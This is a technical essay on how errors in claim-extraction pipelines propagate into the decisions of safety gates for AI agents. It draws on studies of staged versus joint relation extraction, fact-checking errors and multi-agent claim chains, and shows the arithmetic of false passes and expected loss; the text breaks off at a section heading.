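Suppose the extractor is right 98% of the time, and the check flags 30% of the errors and repairs every error it flags. If the check never makes a right claim wrong, accuracy rises to 98.6%. But right claims outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so if the check spoils more than about 6 in every 1,000 right claims, the system would be more accurate without it. A check that only holds an action for a person to review avoids this damage, though its false alarms still waste time.

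### Counting false passes

The designer of a gate needs to know how many dangerous actions get through, which can be very different from the number of wrong claims. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 deployments like the one in the running example contain a vulnerable version of the library. The extractor misreads 2% of versions. Half of its misreadings of vulnerable versions make them look safe, and the gate masks the rest. A later check catches 30% of the dangerous misreadings. The middle column of the table shows the result, and the last column shows the result if the extractor misreads 10% of the vulnerable versions.

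| | 2% misread | 10% misread |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable deployments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Version misread | 20 | 100 |
| Misreading makes the version look safe | 10 | 50 |
| Later check misses it (false passes) | 7 | 35 |

The higher rate is plausible if the extractor makes most of its mistakes where two versions appear side by side. That could easily be true of vulnerable deployments, because an advisory lists the fixed version next to the one in use. An overall accuracy figure would not reveal the problem. If the extractor misreads 10% of the 1,000 vulnerable versions and 1.1% of the other 9,000, it still misreads about 2% overall, so the audit would show the same accuracy as before despite five times as many false passes.

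The catch rate can vary in the same way. A check that only looks for the extracted number in the source might catch 30% of misreadings overall. But it catches none of those where the extractor picked the wrong one of two versions, so all 50 dangerous misreadings would pass.

The auditor should measure each rate on the cases that reach that step. The misreading rate should come from vulnerable deployments, and the catch rate from misreadings that make a vulnerable version look safe. A random sample contains too few of these cases. If 10% of deployments are vulnerable and 2% of those are misread, the auditor would expect only 50 vulnerable deployments and one misreading in a random sample of 500. It is better to collect vulnerable cases deliberately and then scale the results to their real frequency.

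A single estimate also doesn't show how uncertain the inputs are. Suppose the misreading rate could be from 1% to 4%, the dangerous share from 30% to 70%, and the catch rate from 10% to 50%. The number of false passes could then range from about 1.5 to 25. These rough figures are good enough if the operator can tolerate 30 false passes, but the auditor needs better measurements if the limit is 5.

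### Replacing one stage with the right answers

The arithmetic predicts how much harm a stage's errors cause, and oracle substitution measures it. The previous section used this method to compare a gate's decision on the extracted claim with its decision on the reference claim. It works for any stage whose right output the auditor knows:

1. Run the whole chain as it is and record the final decisions.
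2. Replace one stage's output with the right answers, and run the later stages again.
3. Compare the results. The difference estimates how much a perfect version of that stage would improve the chain.
4. Restore the original output and repeat the test for another stage.

The gains from correcting each stage separately may not sum to the gain from correcting them all. If a case contains two errors and either is enough to spoil the decision, correcting only one won't fix it. The auditor should also repeat the unchanged run, because LLM systems can give different answers to identical requests.

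Shimoji (2026), in *A POS Tier Is the Key to Automated Annotation*, applied the method to a pipeline that annotates recordings of Irabu, an endangered language of southern Japan, and examined where the loss occurred. One model tags each word part with its part of speech, such as noun or case particle. Another then labels its grammatical function, such as marking the subject. Shimoji tested the labelling model with hand-made tags, the tagger's output and no tags. The table gives the accuracy of the labels, averaged over five training runs.

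| Word parts tested | Correct tags | Tagger's own tags | No tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 405 | 93.7% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| 371 that the tagger got right | 96.3% | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| 34 that the tagger got wrong | 65.3% | 21.8% | 49.4% |

Correct tags improved accuracy by 4.4 points, but the tagger's own tags improved it by only 0.4, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The loss came almost entirely from the 34 word parts with wrong tags, which did far more harm than having no tag. The labelling model had trained only on correct tags, so it had not learned to ignore wrong ones. If the same holds for a safeguard, an extractor that leaves a doubtful field empty could do less damage than one that guesses.

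Shimoji also added random errors to the correct tags, imitating the kinds of mistake the tagger makes. With these simulated errors, the tags remained useful until about 14% were wrong. The real tagger's tags gave almost no benefit, even though only 11.9% were wrong. Its errors fell on word parts that were hard to label even with correct tags, as the 65.3% in the table shows. A simulation that spreads errors evenly can therefore make a chain look more robust than it is.

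An earlier example comes from relation extraction, the task of finding statements such as "this person was born in this city". Programs do this better when each name is labeled with its type, such as person or place. In a 2016 test on biomedical texts, correct types improved accuracy considerably, but types predicted by another program improved it only marginally.

An auditor who can't rerun the stages can trace errors back by hand. Caselli, Vossen and colleagues did this in *When it's all piling up* (2015) for a system of ten modules that read news articles and built timelines of events involving companies and aircraft. Every module had performed well on its own benchmark, but the timelines had an overall F1 score of only 7.1%. The Airbus timeline should have contained 60 events. The module that identifies who did what found 54 of them and assigned the roles correctly in 41, but only 22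 of those 41 reached the final timeline. Across two of the timelines, the system correctly found and dated 15 of 108 events.

Most of the missing events came from failures at difficult tasks, such as recognising that a noun describes an event or that "the aircraft" means the Airbus A380. Wrong part-of-speech tags caused only 8 failures to detect an event. The modules could also contradict one another, because nothing in the design reconciled their outputs. One module might classify "Ford" as a person while another linked it to the car company. A possible remedy is a joint model, which makes such decisions together. Tracing errors by hand shows which module broke a result, but not whether the later modules would have succeeded with the right input.

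A stage's errors can also be very damaging when they occur but explain few of the final mistakes because they are rare. The pipeline behind *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers of scientific papers, compares what reviewers and authors wrote and then judges who was right. In one part of the pipeline, the judging step's error rate was 31.41% after clean input and 47.45% after imperfect input. But imperfect input was rare and accounted for only 15.73% of the judging errors, measured in words, so perfecting the earlier steps would have left most of the errors in place.

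### What correct labels are worth in fact-checking

Fact-checking systems are closer to agent safeguards, because they also extract claims, label them and combine the labels into a decision. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* compares correct labels with predicted ones. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues used an LLM to split 399 rumours that had spread on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 smaller claims. Human annotators labelled each claim as true, false or unverified and marked the sentences that supported the label. The LLM Qwen3-14B then judged whether each whole rumour was true or false, except for rumours that were themselves unverified.

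The experiment varied the labels on the small claims (human, predicted or none) and the evidence that came with them. The evidence was either the sentences matched to each small claim or the full evidence for the rumour, repeated after every claim. Without splitting, Qwen3-14B had an F1 score of 0.564. The table gives the scores with splitting.

| Labels on the small claims | Matched evidence | Full evidence repeated |
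|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.627 | 0.587 |
| Predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.596 | 0.434 |
| Predicted by a graph neural network | 0.584 | 0.442 |
| None | 0.549 | 0.581 |

Replacing human labels with Qwen's labels lowered performance by 0.03 with matched evidence and by 0.15 with repeated evidence, which was badly organised. Predicted labels were much worse than no labels with repeated evidence, but better than none with matched evidence, perhaps because the final judge could detect when a label conflicted with the sentences beside it. A designer therefore can't estimate the effect of labelling errors without knowing what else the next stage receives.

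Of the two sources of predicted labels, Qwen was better at labelling small claims, with an F1 score of 56.9% against 45.8% for the graph network, but the final results with matched evidence were similar. The graph network labelled 35.0% of the small claims "unverified", compared with 15.8% for Qwen. Akhter and colleagues conclude that abstaining does less harm than a confident wrong label. The evidence for this is thin, because the graph network's final scores varied widely between runs. It also correctly labelled only 3.9% of the false claims, compared with 31.4% for Qwen. A gate that let an agent proceed on "unverified" claims would gain nothing from these abstentions.

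### Errors after the evidence has arrived

A fact-checker can fail because it doesn't find the evidence or because it misuses the evidence it has. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by following 293 claims through a system built on a 9-billion-parameter model. The system searches a collection of texts and gives up to eight passages to the model, which returns a verdict on the claim. Fixed rules then test the verdict and can replace it with "not enough information".

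The researchers searched two collections for evidence on every claim. One contained only evidence that human annotators had selected, so the search could hardly fail. Using this collection comes close to oracle substitution for the search stage. The other was realistic, with 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia or a large archive of web pages for each claim.

With the selected evidence, the search returned everything the annotators considered necessary for 226 of the 228 claims that had any evidence. The system still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong. Of these errors, 62 concerned claims with evidence, and in 56 of those the judge had the complete evidence, so a better search engine would not have corrected those 56.

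Many of the errors were unnecessary abstentions. The system answered "not enough information" for 33 claims that the annotators had labelled true or false and for which the judge had complete evidence. The judge itself abstained on 15 of these claims, and a rule overturned its verdict on the other 18. For example, one claim stated that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge found the right passage and reasoned that the claim was false, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. Because no passage supported the claim, a rule changed the verdict to "not enough information". The rule correctly rejected "supported", but the judge's assessment of the passages already contained the correct answer.

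Across 293 claims, the rules changed 24 verdicts. They removed ten right answers, corrected five wrong ones and did not affect accuracy in the other nine cases. The most harmful rule started a second review whenever a claim seemed to report what somebody had said. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered it because the rule matched "states" as a verb. If the designers had recorded only the final verdicts, they would have blamed the judge for all of these abstentions. Logging each verdict before and after every check takes little effort and prevents this mistake.

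Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points with the realistic collections. On the web claims, the system often failed to retrieve the pages that the annotators had cited, but the evidence had also changed from annotators' summaries to raw pages. On the Wikipedia claims, nearly all the loss came from claims whose correct label was "not enough information". The small collections often contained nothing on the subject, and the judge abstained. With the full Wikipedia, the judge had related pages and tended to give a verdict. Of its 51 errors on these claims, 48 were verdicts of true or false. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether some of those verdicts were justified. If the verdicts were unjustified, an agent that searches more widely could produce more false passes, because it finds more text that looks like support.

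Errors clustered here too. In a separate test, ten judges from eight model families read identical passages. Of 215 claims labelled true or false, 76 had no abstentions, while on 26 at least seven of the ten judges ended with "not enough information". Changing the model would probably not have solved those 26, although some of the passages may have been inadequate.

The study also shows why an auditor should repeat the baseline. When the researchers ran the same configuration twice on the selected evidence, the judge received identical requests for all 293 claims but returned different verdicts for 20. The changes mostly cancelled out in the totals. An auditor who had replaced a stage between the two runs could easily have attributed some of those changes to the replacement.

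### Claims passed from agent to agent

Errors can also shrink as text passes along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three LLM agents on ten topics. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers before writing its own. The researchers scored the extent of unsupported or false claims in each answer on a scale from 0 to 1. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third. But factual accuracy, measured separately, also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

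They then followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected the claim in 35.2% of cases and made it less wrong in 19.4%. It left the error unchanged in 21.3% and made it worse in 7.3%. In another 15.2%, it deleted the claim or made a correct one wrong. Some of the improvement therefore came from deleting claims. That may be acceptable in an essay, but a safeguard must not lose the one sentence that states an exception.

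The chain may not account for all of the improvement, because the agents were different models. The reported averages imply that GPT-5.3 was always the first agent in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 the second and Llama-3-70B the third. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, chains that ended with Llama had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271, while chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had 0.326 and 0.338. All of these are below the 0.418 that GPT-5.3 averaged as the first agent, so the later agents do seem to have helped, but the choice of the last model explains part of the drop.

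Like the systems it measures, the measuring tool can make mistakes when it extracts claims. It uses an LLM and a set of rules to extract them from each answer, and Jamshidi and colleagues acknowledge that this step can introduce errors. If the extractor misses a false claim, the answer looks better than it is. The tool also uses embeddings to match claims between agents and, in part, to compare claims with reference facts. Since embeddings are poor at telling numbers apart, an agent that changed 2.4.1 to 2.4.2 might barely affect the embedding-based part of the score. The fall from 0.422 to 0.272 is therefore weak evidence that a chain of agents would correct a wrong version number.

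## Choosing between joint and staged extraction

A designer who finds that errors in one stage are causing errors in the next can improve the first stage or merge the two. In staged extraction, also called a pipeline, each stage uses the output of the one before, while in joint extraction one model makes the linked decisions together. Most of the evidence comes from relation extraction, which identifies how two entities, such as people, places or products, are related.

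Suppose an extractor reads "Billing still runs Larch 2.4.1, although 2.4.2 fixes the flaw", where Billing is a program and Larch is an invented software library. A staged extractor works in two steps:

1. The entity stage marks "Larch" as a library and "2.4.1" and "2.4.2" as versions.
2. The relation stage takes each pair of marked entities and chooses a relation. It should label Larch and 2.4.1 "installed version", and Larch and 2.4.2 "fixed version".

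Suppose the entity stage misclassifies 2.4.1 as a section number and leaves it unmarked. The relation stage never evaluates the pair of Larch and 2.4.1, so it can't recover the installed version, however accurate it is. At best, the field stays empty, but the relation stage may instead label the only version it has, 2.4.2, as the installed one, and the gate then lets the vulnerable program through.

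A joint extractor can use the relation as evidence about the entity. The word "runs" suggests that an installed version follows, which makes it more likely that 2.4.1 is a version. *Incremental Joint Extraction of Entity Mentions and Relations* (Li and Ji, 2014) gives a real example, "The tire maker still employs 1,400". The number alone doesn't look like a group of people, but "employs" suggests an employment relation, which has to involve people. A strict pipeline can't send that evidence back to the entity stage. *Event Extraction in Large Language Model* (2025), a survey, describes the same one-way flow in event extraction, where a pipeline decides the event type before it identifies the people and objects involved, even though they often indicate the type.

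*Techniques for Jointly Extracting Entities and Relations* (Pawar, Bhattacharyya and Palshikar, 2021) distinguishes two techniques that are both called "joint". A joint model is a single model trained to extract both entities and relations, usually with shared parameters. Joint inference means choosing the entity and relation labels together, even if separate models supplied the probabilities. The difference matters because a joint model can still choose the entity labels first and never revise them.

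### How a relation can correct an entity

An early method used joint inference with two separately trained classifiers. Roth and Yih (2004), in *A Linear Programming Formulation for Global Inference in Natural Language Tasks*, had one classifier give a probability for each possible label of an entity, and another do the same for the relation between each pair. Their method then looks for the set of labels f with the lowest total cost:

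C(f) = Σ −log p(f_u) + Σ [d₁(f_ij, f_i) + d₂(f_ij, f_j)]

The first sum covers every entity and every pair of entities. The label chosen for item u is f_u, and p(f_u) is the probability that the classifier gave it, so an unlikely label adds more to the total. The second sum covers the pairs and enforces the rules. In it, d₁ is 0 if the relation f_ij allows its first entity to have the label f_i, and infinite otherwise, and d₂ does the same for the second entity. The set of labels with the lowest total is therefore the most probable one that breaks no rule.

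In the Larch sentence, suppose the entity classifier gives 2.4.1 a probability of 0.7 of being a section number and 0.3 of being a version. The relation classifier gives "installed version" 0.9 and "no relation" 0.1. A rule says that only a version can be an installed version. If Larch's own label is certain, the costs (with natural logarithms) are:

| Label of 2.4.1 | Relation to Larch | Cost |
|---|---|---|
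| Section number | Installed version | Infinite |
| Section number | None | 2.66 |
| Version | Installed version | 1.31 |
| Version | None | 3.51 |

A pipeline would have kept "section number". Joint inference changes the label to "version" because the evidence for the relation is stronger than the evidence against that label. It can also remove a true claim. If the relation classifier had given "installed version" only 0.6, the best-scoring choice would have been a section number with no relation, and the claim would have been lost. Type rules also don't help when the extractor confuses 2.4.1 with 2.4.2, since both are versions.

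A long sentence has too many combinations of labels to list, so Roth and Yih wrote the problem as an integer linear program. Each possible label is a variable that equals 1 if chosen and 0 if not. Linear equations ensure that each item gets exactly one label and that the labels of relations and entities agree. Standard software finds the best solution.

Roth and Yih tested the method on 1,437 sentences from news articles. It beat their pipeline on all three main entity types and all five relations, though some gains were small. The F1 score rose from 77.9 to 80.1 for locations, from 51.4 to 56.2 for the relation "located in", and from 50.6 to 51.6 for "live in". Without joint inference, 5% to 25% of the correctly labelled relations had at least one wrongly labelled entity. But the researchers supplied the boundaries of every entity, so the experiment tested whether the method could correct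 a wrong label, not whether it could find an entity the first stage had missed.

The method also accepts new rules without retraining. When Roth and Yih told the system that a sentence described a killing, its F1 score for finding who killed whom rose from 81.7 to 86.2. A safeguard could use a similar rule to require exactly one installed version of each library. *An LLM + ASP Workflow for Joint Entity-Relation Extraction* (2025) combines an LLM with logical rules written in answer set programming and reports better results than two earlier methods.

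### The rise of joint models

Li and Ji went further with a single model that also finds the boundaries of entities. It reads a sentence from left to right and keeps the eight best partial analyses. After it read "marcher" in "a marcher from Florida", the top analysis contained no entity, and the correct one, which labeled "marcher" as a person, ranked second. When the model reached "Florida", the combination of a person and a place moved the correct analysis to the top. Adding the relation between them pushed the wrong analysis down to fourth. Li and Ji's own pipeline missed "marcher", so it lost the relation.

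The overall gain was modest. On ACE05, a standard collection of annotated texts, the joint model had an F1 score of 49.5 for relations with correctly identified entities, compared with 48.0 for the pipeline. Most of that gain came from features that describe the whole analysis, such as whether two linked entities have compatible types. Without them, the joint model scored 48.3. Missed entities still caused 318 of the 631 missing relations that Li and Ji examined.

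*End-to-End Relation Extraction using LSTMs on Sequences and Tree Structures* (Miwa and Bansal, 2016) replaced the hand-designed features with a neural network whose entity and relation parts share their lower layers. The network cut the remaining error in the F1 score by 12.1% on ACE05, raising the score to 55.6, and by 5.7% on the older ACE04. The two parts are trained jointly, but inference is still staged. The network finds entities first and then considers only pairs of those entities, so when it misses an entity, it also misses that entity's relations. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training, because the earlier model was not a neural network.

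### A staged system that beat them

By 2020, most researchers expected joint models to do better because they could limit the spread of errors. Zhong and Chen (2020), in *A Frustratingly Easy Approach for Entity and Relation Extraction*, challenged this with two separately trained models. The first classifies every sequence of up to eight words as a type of entity or as no entity. The second processes the sentence once for each pair of entities, with markers around the pair to show their types. It would process the Larch sentence once with markers around "Larch" and "2.4.1" and again with markers around "Larch" and "2.4.2".

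This system beat the best earlier results for relation extraction by 1.8 F1 points on ACE05, 2.8 on ACE04 and 1.7 on SciERC, a collection of scientific abstracts. Part of the margin came from giving the models neighbouring sentences as input. When Zhong and Chen restricted their system to single sentences and used the same pretrained language model as the strongest joint competitor, the margin was 1.4 points on both ACE collections.

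Zhong and Chen attribute the result to the entity and relation tasks needing different information. The words that identify Larch as a library may not be the ones that link it to a particular version. When they made the two models share an encoder, the part that turns text into numbers, the score on ACE05 development data fell from 88.8 to 87.7 for entities and from 64.8 to 64.4 for relations.

Errors still spread from stage to stage. On the same development data, one version of Zhong and Chen's relation model scored 72.6 when given the correct entities and 64.2 when given the entity model's output. On SciERC, the scores were 69.1 and 49.7. The staged system won despite these losses, so its success doesn't show that error propagation is harmless.

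Zhong and Chen tried several remedies. One was ten-fold jackknifing, which trains the relation model on realistic mistakes. They divided the training data into ten parts, labelled the entities in each part with a model trained on the other nine, and trained the relation model on these predicted entities instead of the correct ones. They also passed the relation model more candidate entities, including doubtful ones, so that it would miss fewer. The table gives the F1 scores for relations on development data.

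| How the relation model learned | ACE05 | SciERC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct entities (the standard system) | 64.8 | 49.7 |
| Predicted entities from jackknifing | 63.9 | 48.1 |
| More candidates, marked with types | 64.6 | 50.2 |
| More candidates, marked without types | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| More candidates without types, plus training to predict the types | 63.0 | 48.5 |

None of the remedies clearly helped. Zhong and Chen suspect that jackknifing added noise to the training data. In Roth and Yih's pipeline, by contrast, a relation classifier trained on predicted labels did much better than one trained on correct labels. The part-of-speech experiment on Irabu also suggested that a second stage trained only on correct input can make serious errors when its input is wrong. A designer who trains the second stage therefore has to test both kinds of training data.

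### Unfair comparisons

Margins of one or two points mean little if the systems were scored differently. Strict scoring counts a relation as correct only if the boundaries and types of both entities are right, while boundary scoring ignores the types. In *Let's Stop Incorrect Comparisons in End-to-end Relation Extraction!*, Taillé, Guigue and colleagues (2020) found mismatched scoring in several published papers. Some of these papers compared their own boundary scores with other papers' strict scores, which made their systems look better than they were.

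Taillé and colleagues measured the effect by scoring the same models both ways. On ACE05, boundary scoring added 2.5 to 3 F1 points, more than Zhong and Chen's margin on that collection. On another collection, CoNLL04, it made almost no difference. Each relation there fits only one combination of entity types, so a model that gets the relation right usually gets the types right too.

They also found that one paper had removed every sentence without a relation from both the training and the test data, which made the task easier. It was often unclear, too, whether researchers had added the validation data to the training data before the final test. When Taillé and colleagues did this in their own experiment, the strict score on ACE05 rose from 59.6 to 61.2. They conclude that most of the recent progress came from pretrained language models, not from new ways of combining the two tasks.

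Zhong and Chen report strict and boundary scores separately, so their result doesn't depend on this confusion. The result is good evidence that a staged system can match or beat a joint one, but the margin is too small to establish whether this holds for other texts and models.

### One step or two with an LLM

An LLM can find the library, the version and the relation in a single call, without special training. In *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text*, Belfadel, Gagnant and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with a pipeline that finds the entities first, using 80 incident reports from the French electricity grid. Direct extraction had an F1 score of 26%, compared with 23% for the pipeline. They suggest that errors from the entity step explain the difference. Both scores are poor, and other design choices mattered more. For example, adding definitions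 of the entity and relation types to the prompt raised one model's score for classifying relations from 0.51 to 0.70.

Pipelines of language models can also introduce a new kind of error, in which a later model deletes an earlier model's correct output. *Who Argues What?* (2026) examines models that insert tags into the text of political debates, some for arguments and some for entities such as places. In a pipeline, the second model has to rewrite text that already contains the first model's tags. In one example, the second model put tags around a whole claim and removed two correct location tags inside it. A model that adds all the tags in one pass can't make this mistake. A staged safeguard can avoid it by storing each stage's output separately, so that no later model has to copy it.

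Extractors for fact-checking face a similar choice between one step and two. Claimify, for example, adds missing context (decontextualisation) and splits sentences into claims (decomposition) in separate stages. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) compared running these two stages in either order with doing both in a single call, using biographies written by 12 language models. The table gives three results for each method: the share of claims that followed from the original sentence, the number of claims per biography, and the share of claims that an automated verifier accepted after comparing them with Wikipedia.

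| Method | Claims that follow from the sentence | Claims per biography | Claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split, then add context | 95.9% | 43.5 | 46.0% |
| Add context, then split | 96.8% | 45.5 | 44.6% |
| Both in one call | 96.6% | 36.0 | 47.7% |

The methods were about equally faithful, and the single call needed half as many model requests as the two-step versions. It also produced fewer claims, which could mean less repetition or more omissions. The last column counts how often the verifier accepted a claim, whether or not it was right to, so it doesn't show which method is most accurate. The comparison is also uneven because the two-step versions used an older model for the splitting. *FACT5* (Chowdhury, Fang and Muresan, 2025) adopted a single step for its fact-checker and cites Wanner and colleagues as having found it optimal, but the results don't establish that.

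For a safeguard, the most useful feature of the single-call method is that it outputs each short claim with a version that includes the context. Keeping the short claim can keep an error in the added context from causing a false block. For example, one biography said that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera had begun his wrestling career. The model added another wrestler's real name, and the verifier rejected the expanded claim. When the verifier was given both versions and told to check only the short one, it accepted the claim.

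### What rigid splitting costs

A pipeline can do much more harm if it forces every claim into the same fields. *The Warrant Gap* tests a fact-checker that splits a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, looks for evidence on each field that applies, and combines the results. This method can accept a false claim even when every field has support. In the Larch sentence, the false claim that Billing runs Larch 2.4.2 would pass a check of its separate parts, because "Billing", "runs", "Larch" and "2.4.2" all appear in the text.

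The proposed remedy, SIFT, keeps the fields but adds a step in which the model goes back to the full claim and looks for a passage that supports or contradicts all of it. The system then changes the verdict if necessary. The table compares the accuracy of four methods with two models. FEVER consists mainly of short claims that a single passage can settle, while claims in 5PILS often need evidence from several documents.

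| Method | FEVER, Qwen3-4B | FEVER, Gemma2-9B | 5PILS, Qwen3-4B | 5PILS, Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim in one step | 88.2% | 88.7% | 71.8% | 74.8% |
| Fixed fields | 64.6% | 61.1% | 71.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed fields, then the full claim (SIFT) | 84.5% | 78.7% | 74.3% | 69.9% |
| As many small claims as needed | 87.2% | 93.3% | 66.5% | 76.5% |

Fixed fields lowered accuracy in ten of the study's twelve combinations of model and dataset, and SIFT recovered 53.2% of the loss across those ten. For Gemma2-9B on FEVER, fixed fields lowered accuracy by 27.6 points, and SIFT recovered 17.6 of them. Splitting each claim into as many small claims as necessary avoided most of the loss on FEVER, so the fixed fields caused more of it than splitting did. But for Qwen3-4B on 5PILS, this method did worse than fixed fields.

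The researchers kept the fixed fields because later rules use them and they make a verdict easier to audit. A one-step verdict can be right even when the evidence cited for it is irrelevant. On the DP dataset, Llama3.1-8B was right 67.4% of the time when it judged the whole claim in one step, but an automated check found that the cited passage supported only 29.7% of the claims the model accepted. With SIFT, accuracy fell to 53.8%, while the share of accepted claims with supporting evidence rose to 68.1%. The check is conservative and misses some valid evidence, so the true shares may be higher. A gate needs correct decisions that an auditor can trace to the text, so neither result is good enough alone.

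### Which design suits a safeguard

If a joint extractor reports the installed version as 2.4.2 instead of 2.4.1, its output doesn't show whether it missed 2.4.1 or found both versions and chose the wrong one. A staged extractor produces a list of entities that an engineer can inspect. If 2.4.1 is missing from that list, the error is in the entity stage; otherwise, it is in the relation stage. The engineer can also replace either stage without changing the other.

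Staged extraction is the better choice when ordinary code can do the first stage well. Version numbers follow a pattern, and a package list gives the library names, so a short program can mark nearly every candidate in an advisory. The first stage then misses few entities, which leaves few for a joint model to recover. Staged extraction is also better when a false pass would be serious enough that somebody would have to find out exactly what went wrong.

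Joint extraction is more attractive when the text refers to things indirectly. In "Billing is still on the release from before the March fix", pattern matching will miss the version, and a model may recognise it only by working out how the parts of the sentence relate. A single call is also faster. Joint extraction is a reasonable choice if an independent check compares each claim with the source before the gate uses it, or if a wrong claim can cause only a small delay.

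A designer can combine joint and staged extraction. One call can return the entities, the relation and the exact words that support them, and ordinary code can then apply rules like Roth and Yih's. These extra fields make the claim easier to check, but they don't prove how the model reached it, because the model wrote them. A staged extractor can instead let the relation stage read the whole text and report any entity that seems to be missing from the list. The system would then send the sentence back to the entity stage, which could recover a missed version. In either design, comparing the full claim with the source at the end can catch parts that are correct separately but wrong together.

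The published differences between joint and staged extraction are too small and too dependent on the task to replace a test on the safeguard's own texts. Both designs should use the same LLM in that test, and a claim should count as correct only if the program, library, version and relation are all right. Giving a staged extractor the correct entities shows how much its entity errors lower its score, but not whether a joint model would avoid them. In Zhong and Chen's system, those errors lowered the score by more than 8 points on ACE05, but the system still outscored the joint models.

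## Passing the extractor's uncertainty on to the decision

An extractor usually passes a single value to the next component. In the deployment case, the gate receives "installed version: 2.4.2" with no indication of how close the extractor came to writing 2.4.1. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this loss with an agent that has to choose one of three search queries. The agent gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 in one case, and 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in another. The search engine receives the same query both times, so a near-tie looks as reliable as a firm choice.

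Shi and colleagues also tested how much of a model's uncertainty a later component can recover. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, answered each question 20 times using web search, and the researchers labelled a question "uncertain" if the answers varied widely. A classifier then tried to predict the label from the answer alone, or from the answer with a numerical score, a written description of the uncertainty, or the model's internal activations. The activations worked best, but many commercial models don't expose them. The experiment also didn't measure whether detecting uncertainty improved decisions. For a single field such as a version number, a list of candidates with their probabilities should be enough to pass on the uncertainty.

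### Weighing every possible claim

If the extractor supplies a probability for each possible claim, the next stage can use all of them:

P(decision | text) = Σ P(decision | claim) × P(claim | text)

The sum covers every claim the extractor could have written. P(claim | text) is the probability that the claim is the correct reading of the text. P(decision | claim) is the probability that a decision is right if that claim is correct. This probability is 1 or 0 when the gate applies a fixed rule. The formula assumes the claim contains everything in the text that matters to the decision.

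Suppose the extractor gives these probabilities for the installed version:

| Version | Probability | Decision under the rule | Cost if deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4.2 | 0.90 | Allow | 0 |
| 2.4.1 | 0.08 | Block | 100 |
| 2.3.9 | 0.02 | Block | 100 |

The best guess is 2.4.2, so an ordinary gate allows the deployment. The sum gives "allow" a probability of 0.90, so a gate that picks the more probable decision would allow it too. But deploying has an expected loss of 10 (0.08 × 100 + 0.02 × 100), so if holding the deployment has a loss of 5, a gate that compares expected losses should hold it. With these losses, it should hold any deployment with more than a 5% chance of being vulnerable.

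A third option is to ask a person who can look up the version. Suppose the lookup adds a loss of 1 and always gives the right answer, and the deployment is held if the version turns out to be vulnerable. The expected loss is then 1.5 (1 + 0.10 × 5), lower than for either alternative. Asking has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of a vulnerable version is between about 1% and 80%. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, proposes a gate with the same three outcomes. The gate divides a score for trust in the agent's information and plan by a score for the action's risk, then uses two thresholds on that ratio to decide whether to allow the action, ask or block it. Someone has to choose those thresholds, whereas in the expected-loss calculation they follow from the losses.

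### Lists, samples and weighted features

The exact sum is easy to compute for one claim with three candidate values. But for an action that depends on twelve such claims, the sum has 531,441 terms (3¹²). Researchers developed several approximations for such cases long before LLMs.

The simplest way to pass on the uncertainty is a ranked list of the most probable candidates. If the extractor passes on only its top two versions, the list covers 98% of the probability. The expected loss of deploying is 8 if the missing 2% is safe and 10 if it is vulnerable, so the gate holds the deployment either way. When the missing candidates could change the decision, the gate should treat them as dangerous. The system should standardise the notation before ranking, or the probability of one version may be split between two spellings.

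Another approach is to sample through the whole pipeline. *Learning with Probabilistic Features for Improved Pipeline Models* (Bunescu, 2008) describes a method by Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006) that draws a random output from the first stage according to that stage's probabilities, gives it to the second stage, draws an output there, and so on to the end. After several passes, it takes a majority vote over the final outputs. Each draw depends on the earlier ones, so the choices within a pass fit together. The method needs very few samples when the final answer is yes or no.

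A majority vote is the wrong rule for a gate when one kind of error does more harm than the other. In the example, about 90% of the samples would contain 2.4.2, so the vote would usually be "allow". The gate should instead use the share of samples that lead to "block" as its estimate of the danger. It may also need many samples, because rare readings are easy to miss. Twenty samples have a 12% chance of missing a reading with a probability of 10%, and 50 samples have a 36% chance of missing one with a probability of 2%.

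Bunescu proposes a third approximation, which gives the later stage probabilities as part of its input:

ψ(x, y) = Σ p(z | x) × φ(x, y, z)

Here x is the text, y is a possible output of the later stage, and z is a possible set of labels from the earlier stages. The features φ are the facts that the later stage uses to score y. In an ordinary pipeline, a feature such as "this word is a noun" counts as 1 if the tagger's best guess includes it and 0 if not. In Bunescu's version, it counts as the total probability of the labellings that include it, such as 0.7. The later stage learns from these weighted features during training, whereas the sampling method uses probabilities only when the finished system runs.

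The gains were larger where the earlier stage was weaker. A parser that used part-of-speech tags improved only from 88.51% to 88.70%, because the tagger was already right for 96.25% of words. Another program used the output of the parser, which was less accurate than the tagger, to find mentions of people. Its area under the precision–recall curve rose from 74.38 to 76.78 when it used only features based on the parser's output, and from 77.02 to 77.96 when it used all features.

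Bunescu saved computing time in the second experiment by weighting only the features in the best labelling and ignoring the alternatives. Attaching a probability to the best guess was therefore enough to help. A gate can also use just the best guess and its probability. If the extractor passes on "2.4.2, probability 0.90" and the gate assumes every other version is vulnerable, the expected loss is still 10.

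### When the probability is wrong

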